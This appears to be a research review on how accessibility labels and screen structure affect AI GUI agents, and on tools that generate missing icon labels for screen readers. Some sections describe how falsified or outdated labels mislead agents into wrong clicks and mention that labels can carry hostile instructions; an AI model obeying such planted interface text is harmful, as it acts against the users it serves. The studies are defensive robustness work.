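*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (2024), by Lu, Yang and colleagues, reports an early experiment fairly close to this design. The researchers drew numbered boxes on screenshots and asked GPT-4V, which OpenAI has long since replaced, which number matched an instruction such as clicking the minimise button. GPT-4V chose correctly in 70.5% of 112 tasks with the numbered boxes alone, and in 93.8% when the prompt also included a text description of each box.

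The screenshot, task and model stayed the same, so this is good evidence that descriptions can help a model find a control. It is weaker evidence about developers' labels, because another model wrote the icon descriptions and some may have been wrong. The added text also repeated words already visible on the screen, so part of the 23-point gain may have come from easier reading rather than better understanding of icons.

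### Repairing whole components

Gao ran a larger set of comparisons to develop Affora, a collection of web components with rules for making controls readable to agents. In the first comparison, agents attempted the same tasks on 60 common components, such as dialogs, sliders and date pickers, built in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries. They succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML and between 68.3% and 86.7% with the libraries.

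The code behind a control can therefore matter a great deal even when the task stays the same. But the versions differed in many ways besides their labels. Gao attributes the failures to choices that appear only after a click, roles and states that are hard to recover, and results that leave little trace in the page. Agents also did badly on some plain HTML components. They succeeded with the slider once in three attempts, probably because setting a value is difficult even for an agent that knows what the slider is for.

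Gao repaired faulty components in stages, which gives a better idea of what names might contribute. Agents succeeded 43% of the time with the original components. Correcting the components' semantics, which include names and roles, raised success to 67%. Then exposing the choices and states that an agent needs raised it to 90%.

Names may explain all, some or none of the first 24 points. A well-named `div` may not appear in an agent's list of clickable elements until it also has the button role, so the roles alone could have produced the gain. Gao's index of design rules marks "Every affordance is named, in text" as measured, but none of the reported figures compares components that differ only in their names.

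Another of Gao's studies changed only the appearance of controls and kept the declared layer fixed. It tested five components in 16 visual themes and six layouts. Across the themes, agents that read the page's structure completed 99.5% of tasks, the same as with plain controls. Agents that received screenshots with numbered boxes completed 92%, compared with 94% for plain controls. Appearance hardly mattered in these tasks, but scores so close to 100% leave little room for an effect, and the numbered boxes showed the screenshot agents where the controls were.

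### ARIA, instruction files and callable tools

Gao also compared Affora with three other ways of helping agents get past specific interface faults. The first added ARIA and structured data to the existing page. The second supplied a separate text file, `agent.md`, with instructions for using the interface. The third gave agents tools that let them call a function instead of clicking a button.

| Version of the interface | Main tasks | Harder tasks |
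|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46 of 60 (77%) | 28 of 33 (85%) |
| With ARIA and structured data | 45 of 60 (75%) | 29 of 33 (88%) |
| With an instruction file | 60 of 60 (100%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Rebuilt with Affora | 60 of 60 (100%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

Agents with callable tools succeeded in all 55 of their attempts, but on a different set of actions.

The ARIA result is only weak evidence against labels. With 60 attempts per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The choice of faults is a more important limitation. If an agent fails because a menu's options aren't in the page until someone opens the menu, a better name for the menu won't add them. Extra ARIA didn't fix these particular faults, but missing names could still do harm elsewhere.

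The instruction file worked almost as well as rebuilding the interface, which suggests that agents can use a plain description wherever they find it. But the file wouldn't help screen reader users, because it isn't part of the interface they hear.

### Where the repairs made little difference

Gao then tested interfaces built by other people. On Magento, a shop system used in the WebArena benchmark, Gao introduced a fault into a component and later repaired it. Successes fell from 33 of 216 attempts (15%) to 16 (7%), then recovered to 34 (16%) after the repair. Because success recovered on the same interface, the fault very probably caused the fall. Removing and restoring only the accessible names in this way would come very close to the ideal test. Rewriting Magento components that already worked made no difference, with seven successes in 40 attempts both before and after.

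On WebShop, another simulated shop, Affora's published rules also made no difference to the success rate, which was nine of 117 attempts with and without them. The rules didn't cover the hidden radio buttons that were blocking the agents. After Gao extended the rules, agents succeeded in 80 of 117 attempts, the largest gain in the paper. The gain seems to have come from making choices available to the agent, not from explaining what they were for.

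Tests on two administration apps, shadcn-admin and Ant Design Pro, did involve labels directly. Gao sorted the tasks by whether the target was already visible or hidden behind a label, and by whether that label described what was behind it reasonably well. The table shows success rates before and after the change to Affora.

| Position of the target | shadcn-admin | Ant Design Pro |
|---|---|---|
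| Already visible | 93% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Behind an informative label | 79% → 74% | 0% → 14% |
| Behind an uninformative label | 23% → 64% | 67% → 100% |

In the unmodified shadcn-admin, agents found 79% of the targets behind informative labels and 23% of those behind uninformative ones. The pattern was reversed in Ant Design Pro, where agents never reached the targets behind informative labels in 79 attempts but reached 12 of 18 behind uninformative ones. The two groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty, rather than the labels, could explain both patterns. In two other apps, overall success changed by two points or less.

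The gains from Affora were largest for targets behind uninformative labels, which is consistent with the idea that agents perform worse when a label doesn't indicate what it leads to. The evidence comes mostly from two smaller models, ChatGPT 5.6 Luna and Terra, at a low reasoning setting. Stronger models might recover from a bad label by exploring.

### An online shop and a desktop toolkit

In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of an online shop with the same products and prices, one ordinary and one designed for AI agents. Three models attempted five tasks ten times each on both versions, for 300 runs in total. They fully completed 49.3% of runs on the ordinary version and 89.3% on the agent version. The agent version had more `aria-label` attributes, but it also had machine-readable product data, identifiers on its buttons,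 and extra pages of evidence about the products.

The pattern of gains suggests that the labels weren't the main cause. Success rates rose by about 77 percentage points for both extracting product details and comparing products, the two tasks where ready-made data would help most. Many runs on the ordinary version achieved their main aim but with something missing. If these count as successes, the difference is much smaller, at 78% versus 91.3%. Elnaffar and Rashidi call for studies that test each feature separately.

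In *TACTILE*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) gave desktop agents a software layer that uses accessibility data where an app supplies it and otherwise falls back on text recognition or the screenshot. OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed 41.1% of tasks without the layer and 50.0% with it. Success rose more on tasks where the accessibility data was good (from 45.2% to 55.3%) than on tasks where it was poor (from 27.8% to 33.3%).

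In proportion to the starting scores, the gains were almost equal, at 22% with good accessibility data and 20% with poor data, although the gain in percentage points was nearly twice as large with good data. The group with poor data seems to have been small, because its percentages match 10 and 12 successes out of 36 tasks. The layer also lets an agent press a button through the operating system instead of clicking at coordinates, which could help even if the labels were useless.

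Liu and colleagues report similar gains for four agents on 96 tasks. For each task, they counted the best of three results, one of which was the agent's result without the layer. The score with the layer therefore could not be lower than the score without it, so the reported gains are overstated.

### A fall caused by losing the mouse

In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer, and gave the same tasks to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent completed 78.3% of them with a mouse and keyboard, but only 41.7% in a "screen reader" condition. This drop is the most dramatic result in this area, but it has little to do with labels.

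No label changed between the two conditions, so missing labels don't explain this result. The team disabled the mouse and told the agent to do everything by keyboard. The agent still received screenshots of the full desktop. A screen reader was running, but the agent couldn't use its output or read the accessibility tree, so it couldn't have used hidden labels even if they had been perfect.

The blind and low-vision participants completed 84.6% of the tasks without using the mouse, so keyboard control doesn't have to cause this many failures. They had years of practice and could hear the screen reader. The agent had neither advantage, and it often lost track of which window or dialog was active. The agent was allowed 100 steps instead of 50, so a tighter limit doesn't explain the result.

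In a third condition, the agent saw a view magnified to 150%, and its success rate fell to 28.3%, again with the labels unchanged. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues suggest giving an agent the screen reader's output and the accessibility tree in future tests. If those tests also removed labels from some of the apps, they could measure how labels affect the agent's success.

### Screenshot, structure or both

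Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, came much closer to the ideal test. They gave models a screen as a screenshot, as structure (a text version of its elements) or as both. In some cases they falsified one value in the structure and left the screenshot unchanged. In one example, the screenshot shows a highlighted control with the text "Reservations", but the edited structure gives "Budget Truck". The model had to pick the control's text from a list of options.

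The correct answer was always what the screen showed. The table gives accuracy on 120 questions about text on web pages.

| Model | Screenshot only | Structure only | Both, in agreement | Both, structure false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 93.3% | 100% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90.0% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.0% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 59.5% |
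| InternVL3-8B | 89.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 21.4% |

When the structure was accurate, models scored 7 to 9 points higher with both the structure and the screenshot than with the better of the two alone. However, the questions were about text that the models could already read in the screenshot.

Zhang and colleagues blurred the target on 180 screens so that the screenshot no longer revealed the answer, which is closer to the case of an unlabelled icon. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 59%, about what guessing would give. Adding the correct structure raised it to between 95% and 100%. Accurate text can therefore make up for an uninformative image, although the text in this test contained the whole answer, which a one-word label may not.

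Neither screenshots nor accessibility trees are better for every task. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) includes tasks that depend on background colours or a chart, which are missing from the accessibility tree. Other tasks depend on hidden attributes that are in the tree but not visible in the screenshot. Based on the missing descriptions in AndroidControl, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that agents complement the tree with what they can recover from pixels.

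More text doesn't always help agents. According to *Read More, Think More* (2026), replacing the accessibility tree with a page's full HTML made agents better at filtering and sorting lists but worse at filling in forms and ordering services. Less capable models did worse overall. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) reorganised the accessibility tree and cut it to 22% of its original length, and agents' success on the desktop benchmark OSWorld rose by 5.1 points on average. A good label may help an agent less if the agent has to find it among hundreds of irrelevant entries.

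### When text and image disagree

The last column of the table shows how badly false text can mislead a model that also has an accurate screenshot. Some of those errors could come from questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so Zhang and colleagues defined a stricter measure:

perception–fusion gap = questions answered correctly from the screenshot alone, but with the false value when given both / all questions answered correctly from the screenshot alone

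The gap ranged from 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 75% for InternVL3-8B. Two people who received the same screenshots and structure followed the false value only 3% of the time.

With these figures in the formula for the ideal test, and the screenshot-only score as *a*₀, the structure would have to be correct at least 68% of the time to help Qwen2.5-VL-7B on average, and 86–88% of the time to help the other four models. The thresholds are high because the models could read the screen well without help. A model that often misjudges unlabelled icons has more to gain from correct labels, so it could benefit even if the labels were less reliable.

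Zhang and colleagues also removed false text, which is another step in the ideal test. GPT-5.4 gave the false answer 55% of the time when the structure contained the false value. Deleting only that value and keeping the text around it lowered the rate to 14%, so that one string caused most of the errors. Telling the model to treat the screenshot as authoritative had a similar effect, lowering the rate to 10%.

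Models were much harder to mislead about whether something was an icon. In 50 cases from mobile apps, the interface structure listed an icon, image or switch as a text label. Five of the seven models relied on the image rather than the structure in 80–98% of cases. GPT-5.4 nano did so in 42%, and OS-Atlas-7B, an agent model trained to act on interface structure, in 40%.

That is only mildly reassuring about hallucinated purposes. A model can see that a bin is an icon, so it has good grounds for rejecting text that denies this, but the image doesn't show whether the bin archives or deletes a draft. If the bin is wrongly labelled "Archive", the image provides only weak evidence against the label, and a model may have less basis for rejecting it than in these tests.

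The team also collected real conflicts from 38 websites. In 48 of the cases they scored, an element's `aria-label` differed substantially from its visible text. Four open models gave the `aria-label` as the answer no more than 5% of the time. Not using it was correct, since the question asked what the screen showed, and many such labels describe a control without contradicting its visible text. An icon button has no visible text to conflict with its label, so this result can't be extended to unlabelled icons.

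Outdated structure was far more misleading. A clock or price on a web page often changes between when an agent's software reads the page's structure and when it takes the screenshot. In 42 such cases, the four models gave the outdated value 38–88% of the time. A control's label can also go out of date, for example if an app changes a Play button to Pause but keeps the old description.

The structure may also list elements that aren't on the screen. On 114 such elements from Rico, three models reported the missing element as visible in 75–99% of cases. Qwen3-VL-30B did so in only 19%, but it was among the models most easily misled by false web text. A larger model therefore isn't necessarily more resistant to every kind of false structure.

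### What false names do to clicks

An agent has to click as well as answer, and how it specifies its target turned out to matter greatly. In tests on Android, Zhang and colleagues gave the target's name to another element but left the screenshot and positions unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then had to select the target in one of four ways.

| How the agent specifies a control | Errors with true names | Followed the false name |
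|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 43% | 11% |
| Element identifier | 12% | 64% |
| Number in a list | 4% | 90% |
| Text label | 2% | 98% |

True names made this agent much more accurate, but false ones made it much easier to mislead. Some of the 43% error rate for coordinates must come from poor pointing, which better-trained models would reduce. UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, two models trained to give coordinates, followed false names in only 2–7% of cases. But coordinates don't offer complete protection. When the team added a list entry for an element that wasn't on the screen, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still acted on it 84% of the time.

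Agents also rarely recovered from a first mistake. In short web tasks of up to six clicks, the team falsified the structure only at the first step. When a task needed at least two steps and the agent followed the false name, the wrong click changed the page, and the agent recovered at most 3% of the time even though everything it received afterwards was accurate.

Telling an agent to trust the screenshot worked well for questions but hardly affected its clicks. When it had to pick from a list, it still followed the false text in 92–97% of cases. A more elaborate remedy cropped the screenshot around the chosen control, checked whether it matched the goal, and searched for a better match if it didn't. This lowered the error rate by 24–44 percentage points, but agents still failed in 56–75% of cases. The remedy also depends on visible evidence, so it couldn't reveal that a button with a bin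 icon archives drafts.

### Advice to website owners

Companies that make agents have been telling website owners to improve their accessibility markup. Google recommends checking that a page has a complete accessibility tree, but gives no measurements to support its advice on missing labels. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a help page for its Atlas browser, advised owners to add "descriptive roles, labels, and states" to buttons, menus and forms. It said this would help ChatGPT recognise what each element does, but gave no data.

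Atlas no longer exists. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that it would close on 9 August and that its agent features would move into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's help page is now *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* and no longer includes the ARIA advice. OpenAI most likely removed the advice because the product is gone, so the removal doesn't suggest that it has abandoned the idea.

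The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the original advice as a reminder that agents have much in common with assistive technologies. The accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli (2025) objected strongly in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*. He argues that ARIA should only be a fallback for what HTML cannot express, and that sites using it are generally less accessible. He also expects marketers to fill ARIA labels with keywords, as they have for decades with image `alt` text, and says he has already seen this in `aria-label`. In June 2026 he added that Google was now describing the accessibility tree as agents' "primary data model", which he expects to encourage more abuse.

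The experiments partly support Roselli. Agents did best with plain HTML in Gao's comparison of components, and adding ARIA to faulty interfaces didn't consistently help. His point about accessibility rests on a correlation, and WebAIM cautioned that page complexity may explain it. The forecast about keywords is harder to assess because none of these studies measured how common the practice is. But false names can mislead agents that choose controls by name, so a dishonest site owner would have a motive to use them.

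The two sides disagree less about icon buttons than they appear to, because even in plain HTML the developer has to supply a name for the button. Roselli's warning applies more strongly to controls that already have good visible text, which an `aria-label` would override. Agents should treat labels as untrusted text, because a label can carry hostile instructions.

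## Whether models can write the missing labels

Correct labels help the screen readers and agents that depend on them, but developers leave many icon buttons unlabelled. An obvious remedy is to have a model write the missing labels. This is a form of functionality captioning in which the caption must be short enough for a screen reader to announce.

A label-writing model may have more to work with than a picture of the icon:

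| Evidence | What it might add for the bin button | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Icon crop | The shape of a bin | Other apps use the same shape for other functions |
| Full screen | Someone is writing a message | The screen may be half-built when the developer needs the label |
| Nearby text | The word "Draft" beside the button | The closest text may belong to another control |
| Code metadata | An identifier such as `discard_draft` | Developers reuse code, so an identifier can be out of date |
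| Next screen | The draft has gone | Something has to press the button first |

### Two early systems

LabelDroid, the model in *Unblind Your Apps*, took only the cropped icon as input. An image network turned the crop into numbers, and a second network generated the label one word at a time. The researchers trained it on 15,595 image buttons that developers had labelled, after removing filler such as "untitled". On 1,879 buttons from other apps, its label matched the developer's word for word 60.7% of the time.

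That figure understates LabelDroid's accuracy, because two labels can differ in wording and mean the same thing. The team examined 98 mismatches and found that 54 were real mistakes. In 41 others, LabelDroid's label described the same function in different words, such as "open navigation drawer" for "menu", and in the remaining three the developer's label was wrong. If those cases are typical, about 78% of all the labels were acceptable.

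Unlabelled buttons may be harder to label, though. Every button in this test had a developer's label, and developers probably take more care over common controls. The team therefore also tested LabelDroid on 156 unlabelled buttons from 12 popular apps. Its labels scored higher than those written by three junior developers, but there was only one evaluator.

Some apps omit a control's whole entry in the accessibility tree, not just its name, so a screen reader skips it. To address this, Zhang, de Greef and colleagues (2021) at Apple trained a model, described in *Screen Recognition*, to find controls from pixels alone. The training data came from 77,637 iPhone screens on which forty workers had marked and classified the elements. Other software then grouped the controls, put them in reading order and predicted which ones respond to a tap. To name icons, the system used an icon recogniser already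 in iOS.

The detector's mean average precision was 71.3%. This score measures how closely the model's boxes and element types match the workers', not whether an icon's name is right. Nine screen reader users tried the system on apps of their choice, and the team reports that it made some previously inaccessible apps usable.

Some icon recognisers chose from a fixed list of icon types. Google's IconNet, part of its Voice Access app, could detect 31 types at launch, VentureBeat reported. A fixed list can cover common icons like a magnifying glass, but it has no entry for an unusual function.

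### What the scores measure

Newer systems write free text, and researchers usually grade it by comparing its words with a label that a person wrote. Three measures are common:

- *BLEU* starts from the share of the generated label's words and word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU-1 counts single words, while BLEU-2 combines single words and pairs.
- *ROUGE* puts more weight on how much of the reference the generated label recovers. A common version, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that both contain in the same order.
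- *CIDEr* also compares word sequences but gives rare ones more weight, so a match on "playlist" counts for more than a match on "the".

Suppose the reference is "save the file" and a model writes "delete the file". Two of the three words match, so BLEU-1 is 67%. One of the two word pairs matches as well, which gives

BLEU-2 = √(2/3 × 1/2) = 58%

The longest shared series is "the file", so ROUGE-L is also 67%.

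For CIDEr, each word sequence has a weight that depends on how many icons in the test set have it in their references:

weight = frequency in the label × log(number of icons / number of icons with that sequence)

The measure compares the weights in the two labels for sequences of one, two, three and four words. Each comparison gives a similarity from 0 to 1. On the scale most papers use, and with a single reference,

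CIDEr = 1,000 × (similarity₁ + similarity₂ + similarity₃ + similarity₄) / 4

In an invented test set of 1,000 icons, the word "the" occurs in the references for 500 icons, "file" for 50, and "save" and "delete" for 20 each. The pair "the file" occurs for 20 icons, and "save the" and "delete the" for 10 each. The similarity between "save the file" and "delete the file" is then 0.38 for single words, 0.42 for pairs and 0 for longer sequences, so CIDEr is about 200.

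| Generated label | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| save the file | 100% | 100% | 100% | 750 | Right |
| delete the file | 67% | 58% | 67% | 200 | Wrong |
| store document | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Right |

The label that could make users lose their work scores far higher than a correct label that uses different words. Even the exact match scores below 1,000, because a three-word label contains no four-word sequence.

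A CIDEr score is therefore not a percentage and can't be converted into the share of functions a system labels correctly. With labels like these, a system could average about 190 by matching a quarter of the references exactly and sharing no words with the rest, or 200 by getting every verb wrong. Some other measures give credit for synonyms, but they still reward the words that a false label shares with the reference.

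### Labelling during development

Haque and Csallner (2025), in *Early Accessibility*, describe Alticon, a tool that labels an icon while the developer is still building the screen. In a survey of 52 mostly junior developers, 44% wanted this help as soon as they added an element, while 16% wanted to wait until at least one whole screen was ready.

Alticon works in five steps:

1. When a developer adds an `ImageButton` or `ImageView`, the tool reads the name of the screen and the button's type, identifier and text.
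2. It collects the same details from the container around the button and from the other elements in that container.
3. Text recognition software reads any words drawn inside the icon, such as "Live".
4. The tool sends all this to a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o with a request for a label of two to seven words about the icon's function.
5. It writes the answer into the app's layout file.

One version also sends the icon image. A cheaper version replaces the image with a word or two that GPT-4o has already generated to describe the icon's type.

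The extra evidence can improve a label, as it did for the rewind button in a meditation app. One reference label was "go back 15 seconds". PaliGemma, a vision-language model fine-tuned on app captions, labelled the button "refresh". Alticon, which was given the identifier `rewind_button` and the image, produced the reference label exactly.

Haque and Csallner compared the systems on 1,635 icons with human captions:

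| System | Evidence | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| LabelDroid, retrained | Icon | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | Icon and code metadata | 61.6 |
| PaliGemma | Icon | 101.3 |
| PaliGemma | Icon in its container | 123.5 |
| PaliGemma | Full screen | 127.1 |
| Alticon, text version | Code metadata and icon type | 134.3 |
| Alticon, image version | Icon and code metadata | 138.3 |

Most of PaliGemma's gain came from seeing the container, and the rest of the screen added little. PaliGemma was fine-tuned on full screens, so it may have done worse on icon crops partly because they were unfamiliar input. Alticon's results also support the value of context. Removing the details of the container and its contents lowered the image version's score by about 8 points, compared with 3 for removing the button's identifier and 2 for removing the text inside the icon.

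The jump from 61.6 to 138.3 after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Alticon was trained on 1,425 captioned icons and may have learned mainly how the annotators phrase captions. GPT-4o could already have identified most of the functions correctly but described them in other words.

In a small survey, four people, one of them an author of the paper, rated labels for 50 icons from 1 to 5. The image version of Alticon averaged 4.1, the same as the human captions, while the text version averaged 3.9 and PaliGemma 3.6. CIDEr had put the three systems in the same order, which is some evidence that it can rank them. But the survey left out GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much Alticon's training improved the content of the labels.

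The raters and the people who wrote the reference captions all worked from screenshots. For one icon in a New York subway app, the reference captions were "go to step 3", "third bus stop" and "view alternate route". A high score therefore means that a label matches what people guessed from a picture, which may not be what the button does.

Cost is a minor obstacle. Fine-tuning the image version cost about $37, and labelling all the test icons cost about $2, or roughly an eighth of a cent per icon.

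### From Alticon to Altify

*Altify* (Haque and Csallner, 2026) presents a successor to Alticon with the same test scores as Alticon's image version. The important change is that, in the last step, Altify offers its label as a suggestion, which the developer can accept, revise or regenerate. In the survey, 79% of developers rated the ability to edit or approve labels as important.

Haque and Csallner also inspected 50 of the labels that shared the fewest words with the references. In 32 cases the surrounding code had caused the label to differ from the reference, in 11 the icon's appearance was misleading, and in seven the human captions disagreed with each other. They conclude that the low scores reflected ambiguity rather than unusable labels.

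That seems generous, because Altify labelled one icon in a browser app "play button" when it was an advertisement, according to its captions. That label would mislead anyone who relied on it. The inspection also can't show how common such errors are, because it covered only labels with little overlap. A label like "delete the file" for a save button would have scored too well to be included.

### Looking at the next screen

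Pressing a button is a more direct way to learn what it does. In *Caption*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and Nie (2025) designed a tool that clicks the button, waits for a set time and captures the next screen. A language model then writes the label from the button, the original screen and the new one. They gave the model the new screen as an image, as a written description and as both, and found no detectable difference in label quality.

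The evaluation used 480 buttons from three collections of Android recordings that already contained the next screen. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the labels, and seven raters compared them in pairs:

| Caption's label compared with | Preferred Caption | Preferred the other | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human caption | 52.2% | 25.7% | 22.1% |
| A language model's label from the first screen only | 39.5% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

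The second comparison is the better test of whether the next screen helps, because both labels came from a language model. The difference is statistically significant but small. The first screen may already show enough to label most buttons. Zhong and colleagues' examples suggest that the next screen helps most when a button has a generic icon or does something its appearance doesn't indicate.

Raters' preferences also don't measure accuracy, since a rater can prefer the better-written of two false labels. Agreement between raters was only moderate, and the researchers have not yet tested the tool with regular screen reader users.

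Even pressing a control doesn't always reveal what it does. A bin icon that archives a draft and one that deletes it could both return the user to the same list of messages, with no visible difference unless the app briefly displays something like "Draft archived".

### Retrieving similar icons

Wu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Bridging the Semantic Void*, a paper from the 2026 Web for All conference, give the model labelled examples to consult. Interviews with eight blind and low-vision people led them to include both what a control is and what it does. The system works like this:

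1. GPT-4o describes icons from two existing datasets, using an enlarged image, nearby text and metadata. Another model, Qwen2-VL, discards descriptions that don't match what the icon looks like, and GPT-4o rewrites the rest in one fixed sentence pattern. This produces 33,205 descriptions.
2. The team fine-tunes Qwen2-VL-7B on these descriptions.
3. For a new icon, an image model called CLIP searches a store of labelled icons for the ones that look most similar.
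4. A separate model puts the icon's outline into words, ignoring colour and texture, and searches for icons with similar outlines. A camera might be a rectangle with a round lens.
5. A filter ranks the candidates and keeps five. The fine-tuned model then writes a description from the new icon and these examples.

The outline search is meant for icons drawn in an unfamiliar style. A brightly coloured house icon might not closely resemble any stored house icon, but it still has the outline of a triangular roof on a square base.

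On AMEX, a collection of Android screens, the results were:

| Version | Suitable match among the five | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, unmodified | – | 94.6 |
| Fine-tuned, image search only | 75.1% | 182.8 |
| Fine-tuned, outline search only | 72.4% | 180.5 |
| Fine-tuned, both searches | 82.4% | 185.3 |

The full system's CIDEr score is almost twice that of its base model, but part of the gain may come from matching the references' wording rather than naming more functions correctly, because the unmodified model had no training in their style. The team also reports no result for fine-tuning without retrieval, so the contribution of the retrieved examples is unknown. Using both searches instead of image search alone added only 2.5 points.

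The score peaked with five examples and fell with seven or ten, which Wu and colleagues attribute to icons that look similar but do different things. This problem also limits the method as a whole, because both searches start from the icon's appearance. They can both correctly match a bin icon and still retrieve the wrong function.

Wu and colleagues describe the retrieved labels as verified, but the checks compare a description with the icon's pixels and don't include pressing the control. When GPT-4o rewrites a description, it is instructed to return an error if the description doesn't state a clear function. The paper doesn't describe a similar way for the finished system to decline to give a label, and blind users have not yet tested the system.

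### When a guess becomes the label

All these methods make some mistakes, and saving a generated label can make the mistakes harder to find. Once a tool writes "Discard" into the content description of a bin button, the entry looks the same as one from a developer who knew what the button did, and nothing marks it as a guess for the screen readers, agents or researchers that read it later.

At the coverage Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in AndroidControl, about 373 of 1,000 icon buttons would have no description. If a generator filled in all of them and was right 85% of the time (an invented figure), 317 would get a correct label and 56 a false one. An automated audit would then report no missing labels, and users could no longer tell which buttons were unknown, as they could when the labels were missing.

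Stored guesses can also affect later guesses. TalkBack automatically runs icon recognition only on unlabelled controls, so a stored label prevents that second attempt. Haque and Csallner suggest that Alticon might improve if it also used existing content descriptions, which would let one generated label influence the next. Zhong and colleagues propose training other models on Caption's labels. If a false label enters such a training set, a model may learn it, and a benchmark built from the same data would count the error as correct.

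This is a reason to record where a label came from, not to leave buttons unlabelled. Developers can check each suggestion, as Altify allows. They usually know whether a bin button archives or deletes, so this is a much better check than asking a second model to look at the same icon. It works only if they read the suggestions carefully. In Haque and Csallner's survey of 24 people about an Alticon prototype, 54% rarely or never added accessibility labels, and some of them might accept whatever the tool offered. Haque and Csallner plan to test Altify in real development work but haven't yet measured how many false suggestions developers catch. Developer review also can't help with older apps that nobody maintains.

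### When pressing the button is unsafe

A tool can check what an unlabelled control does by pressing it, without the original developer's help, but some presses do harm. They may send a message, place an order, delete a file or call someone. If a tool on a blind person's phone pressed an unlabelled bin icon to find out what it did, it might delete a draft before the user heard the label.

The tool can't simply skip dangerous controls, because it doesn't yet know what each control does. It could avoid icons that look risky, but pressing a control would be most informative when its icon is misleading. Restoring a saved copy of the phone would bring back a deleted draft, but it wouldn't recall a message that had already been sent.

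Pressing controls is much safer in a test version of the app with invented data. The workers who gathered screens for Apple's system used placeholder accounts where they could, and Zhang and colleagues had them skip apps that required card details or sensitive personal information. Those precautions protect people but leave out many of the apps where a wrong label would matter most. Pressing a control once also shows what it does in only one state.

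### What VoiceOver and TalkBack offer

A third reply is to mark generated labels as guesses, as Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, already does. When it finds an unlabelled triangle in a music app, it might announce "Possibly Play button", according to Apple's *Use VoiceOver Recognition on your iPhone or iPad*. Users can replace the word with a short sound or turn the warning off. The wording is useful because it marks the control's function as uncertain, not just its shape. But "possibly" doesn't distinguish a nearly certain guess from one little better than chance.

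VoiceOver also doesn't save its guessed labels in the app. The American Foundation for the Blind explains that Screen Recognition, the feature that grew out of Apple's research, scans the visible screen on the user's device. A commenter in the AppleVis forum thread *Is this possible with the SE2020* warned other users that the controls don't stay labelled. That is inconvenient, but it also means that a wrong guess doesn't become permanent.

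Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes two newer features. Explore Screen gives a detailed description of the screen, and Ask About Screen answers follow-up questions about it. Both need a phone that supports Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. People can also turn on Screen Recognition for individual apps. All three features are part of VoiceOver Recognition, which Apple warns people not to rely on in high-risk situations.

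TalkBack has developed in a similar direction:

- Version 13.0 introduced automatic descriptions of unlabelled icons, according to Google's *What's new with TalkBack 13.0*.
- Version 14.1 added descriptions of images, as Google's *What’s new with TalkBack 14.1* explains. A small model called Garcon wrote descriptions of this kind until Google replaced it with Gemini Nano, because Garcon's answers were short and generic, Zhang and Lillianfeld (2024) report.
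- Version 16.0 can summarise the whole screen and answer questions about it through Gemini, according to Google's *What’s new with TalkBack 16.0*.

Describing photographs better doesn't mean TalkBack is also better at naming what a button does. Google's release notes don't mention a spoken warning such as "possibly" for icons, although TalkBack may give one. Neither company's help pages give figures for how often the announced function is wrong.

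## What wrong descriptions cost blind users

A screen reader could describe the bin button to a blind user in three ways. "Unlabelled button" gives no function, "Possibly archive" gives a guess and marks it as one, and "Archive" states the same guess as a fact. If the button deletes the draft, the last two are equally wrong, but "possibly" gives the user a reason to check before pressing, while "Archive" sounds just like a label from the app's developer.

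A sighted person who gets a wrong description of a control can look at the screen, see a bin icon and doubt the description. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people who make 3D models, notes that blind users have no independent way to confirm what an AI system tells them about an image.

### The claim that silence is safer

Wu and colleagues argue that confident but incorrect descriptions are "more harmful than missing descriptions", because they give blind users false certainty. They base this mainly on the interviews that shaped their label-writing system. They spoke to seven blind people and one with low vision, for about 25 minutes each. Three were students, and the rest had jobs such as teaching and accessibility testing.

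The participants wanted to know both what a control is and what it does. One teacher said, "I need to know what will happen after I click it". Without names, the accessibility tester couldn't tell apart similar icons, such as different kinds of arrow. The length of a description mattered less, because experienced users run their screen readers so fast that a few extra words take little time.

Two participants worried most about banking and government apps. If a screen reader announced a "Delete" button as "Save", they could lose data or money. Wu and colleagues add that many blind people put off exploring new services until a sighted person can confirm what the buttons do.

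These fears are reasonable, but the interviews didn't measure how often such mistakes happen or compare the harm from wrong and missing labels. The paper also gives an error rate of up to 50% for image recognition in mainstream screen readers, but that figure is one student's estimate from daily use and isn't specific to buttons.

Wu and colleagues' label format adds to the danger they describe. Their training labels follow a fixed sentence pattern that covers what a control is and what it does but leaves no room for uncertainty, so a system that follows the pattern will state any wrong function as fact.

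### The case for a fallible guess

Giving no description is also risky, because someone who hears "unlabelled button" has to skip it, ask for help, or press it to see what happens. If the button deletes a draft, pressing it to find out will always lose the draft, whereas with a model that is right 90% of the time, the user would usually have known beforehand.

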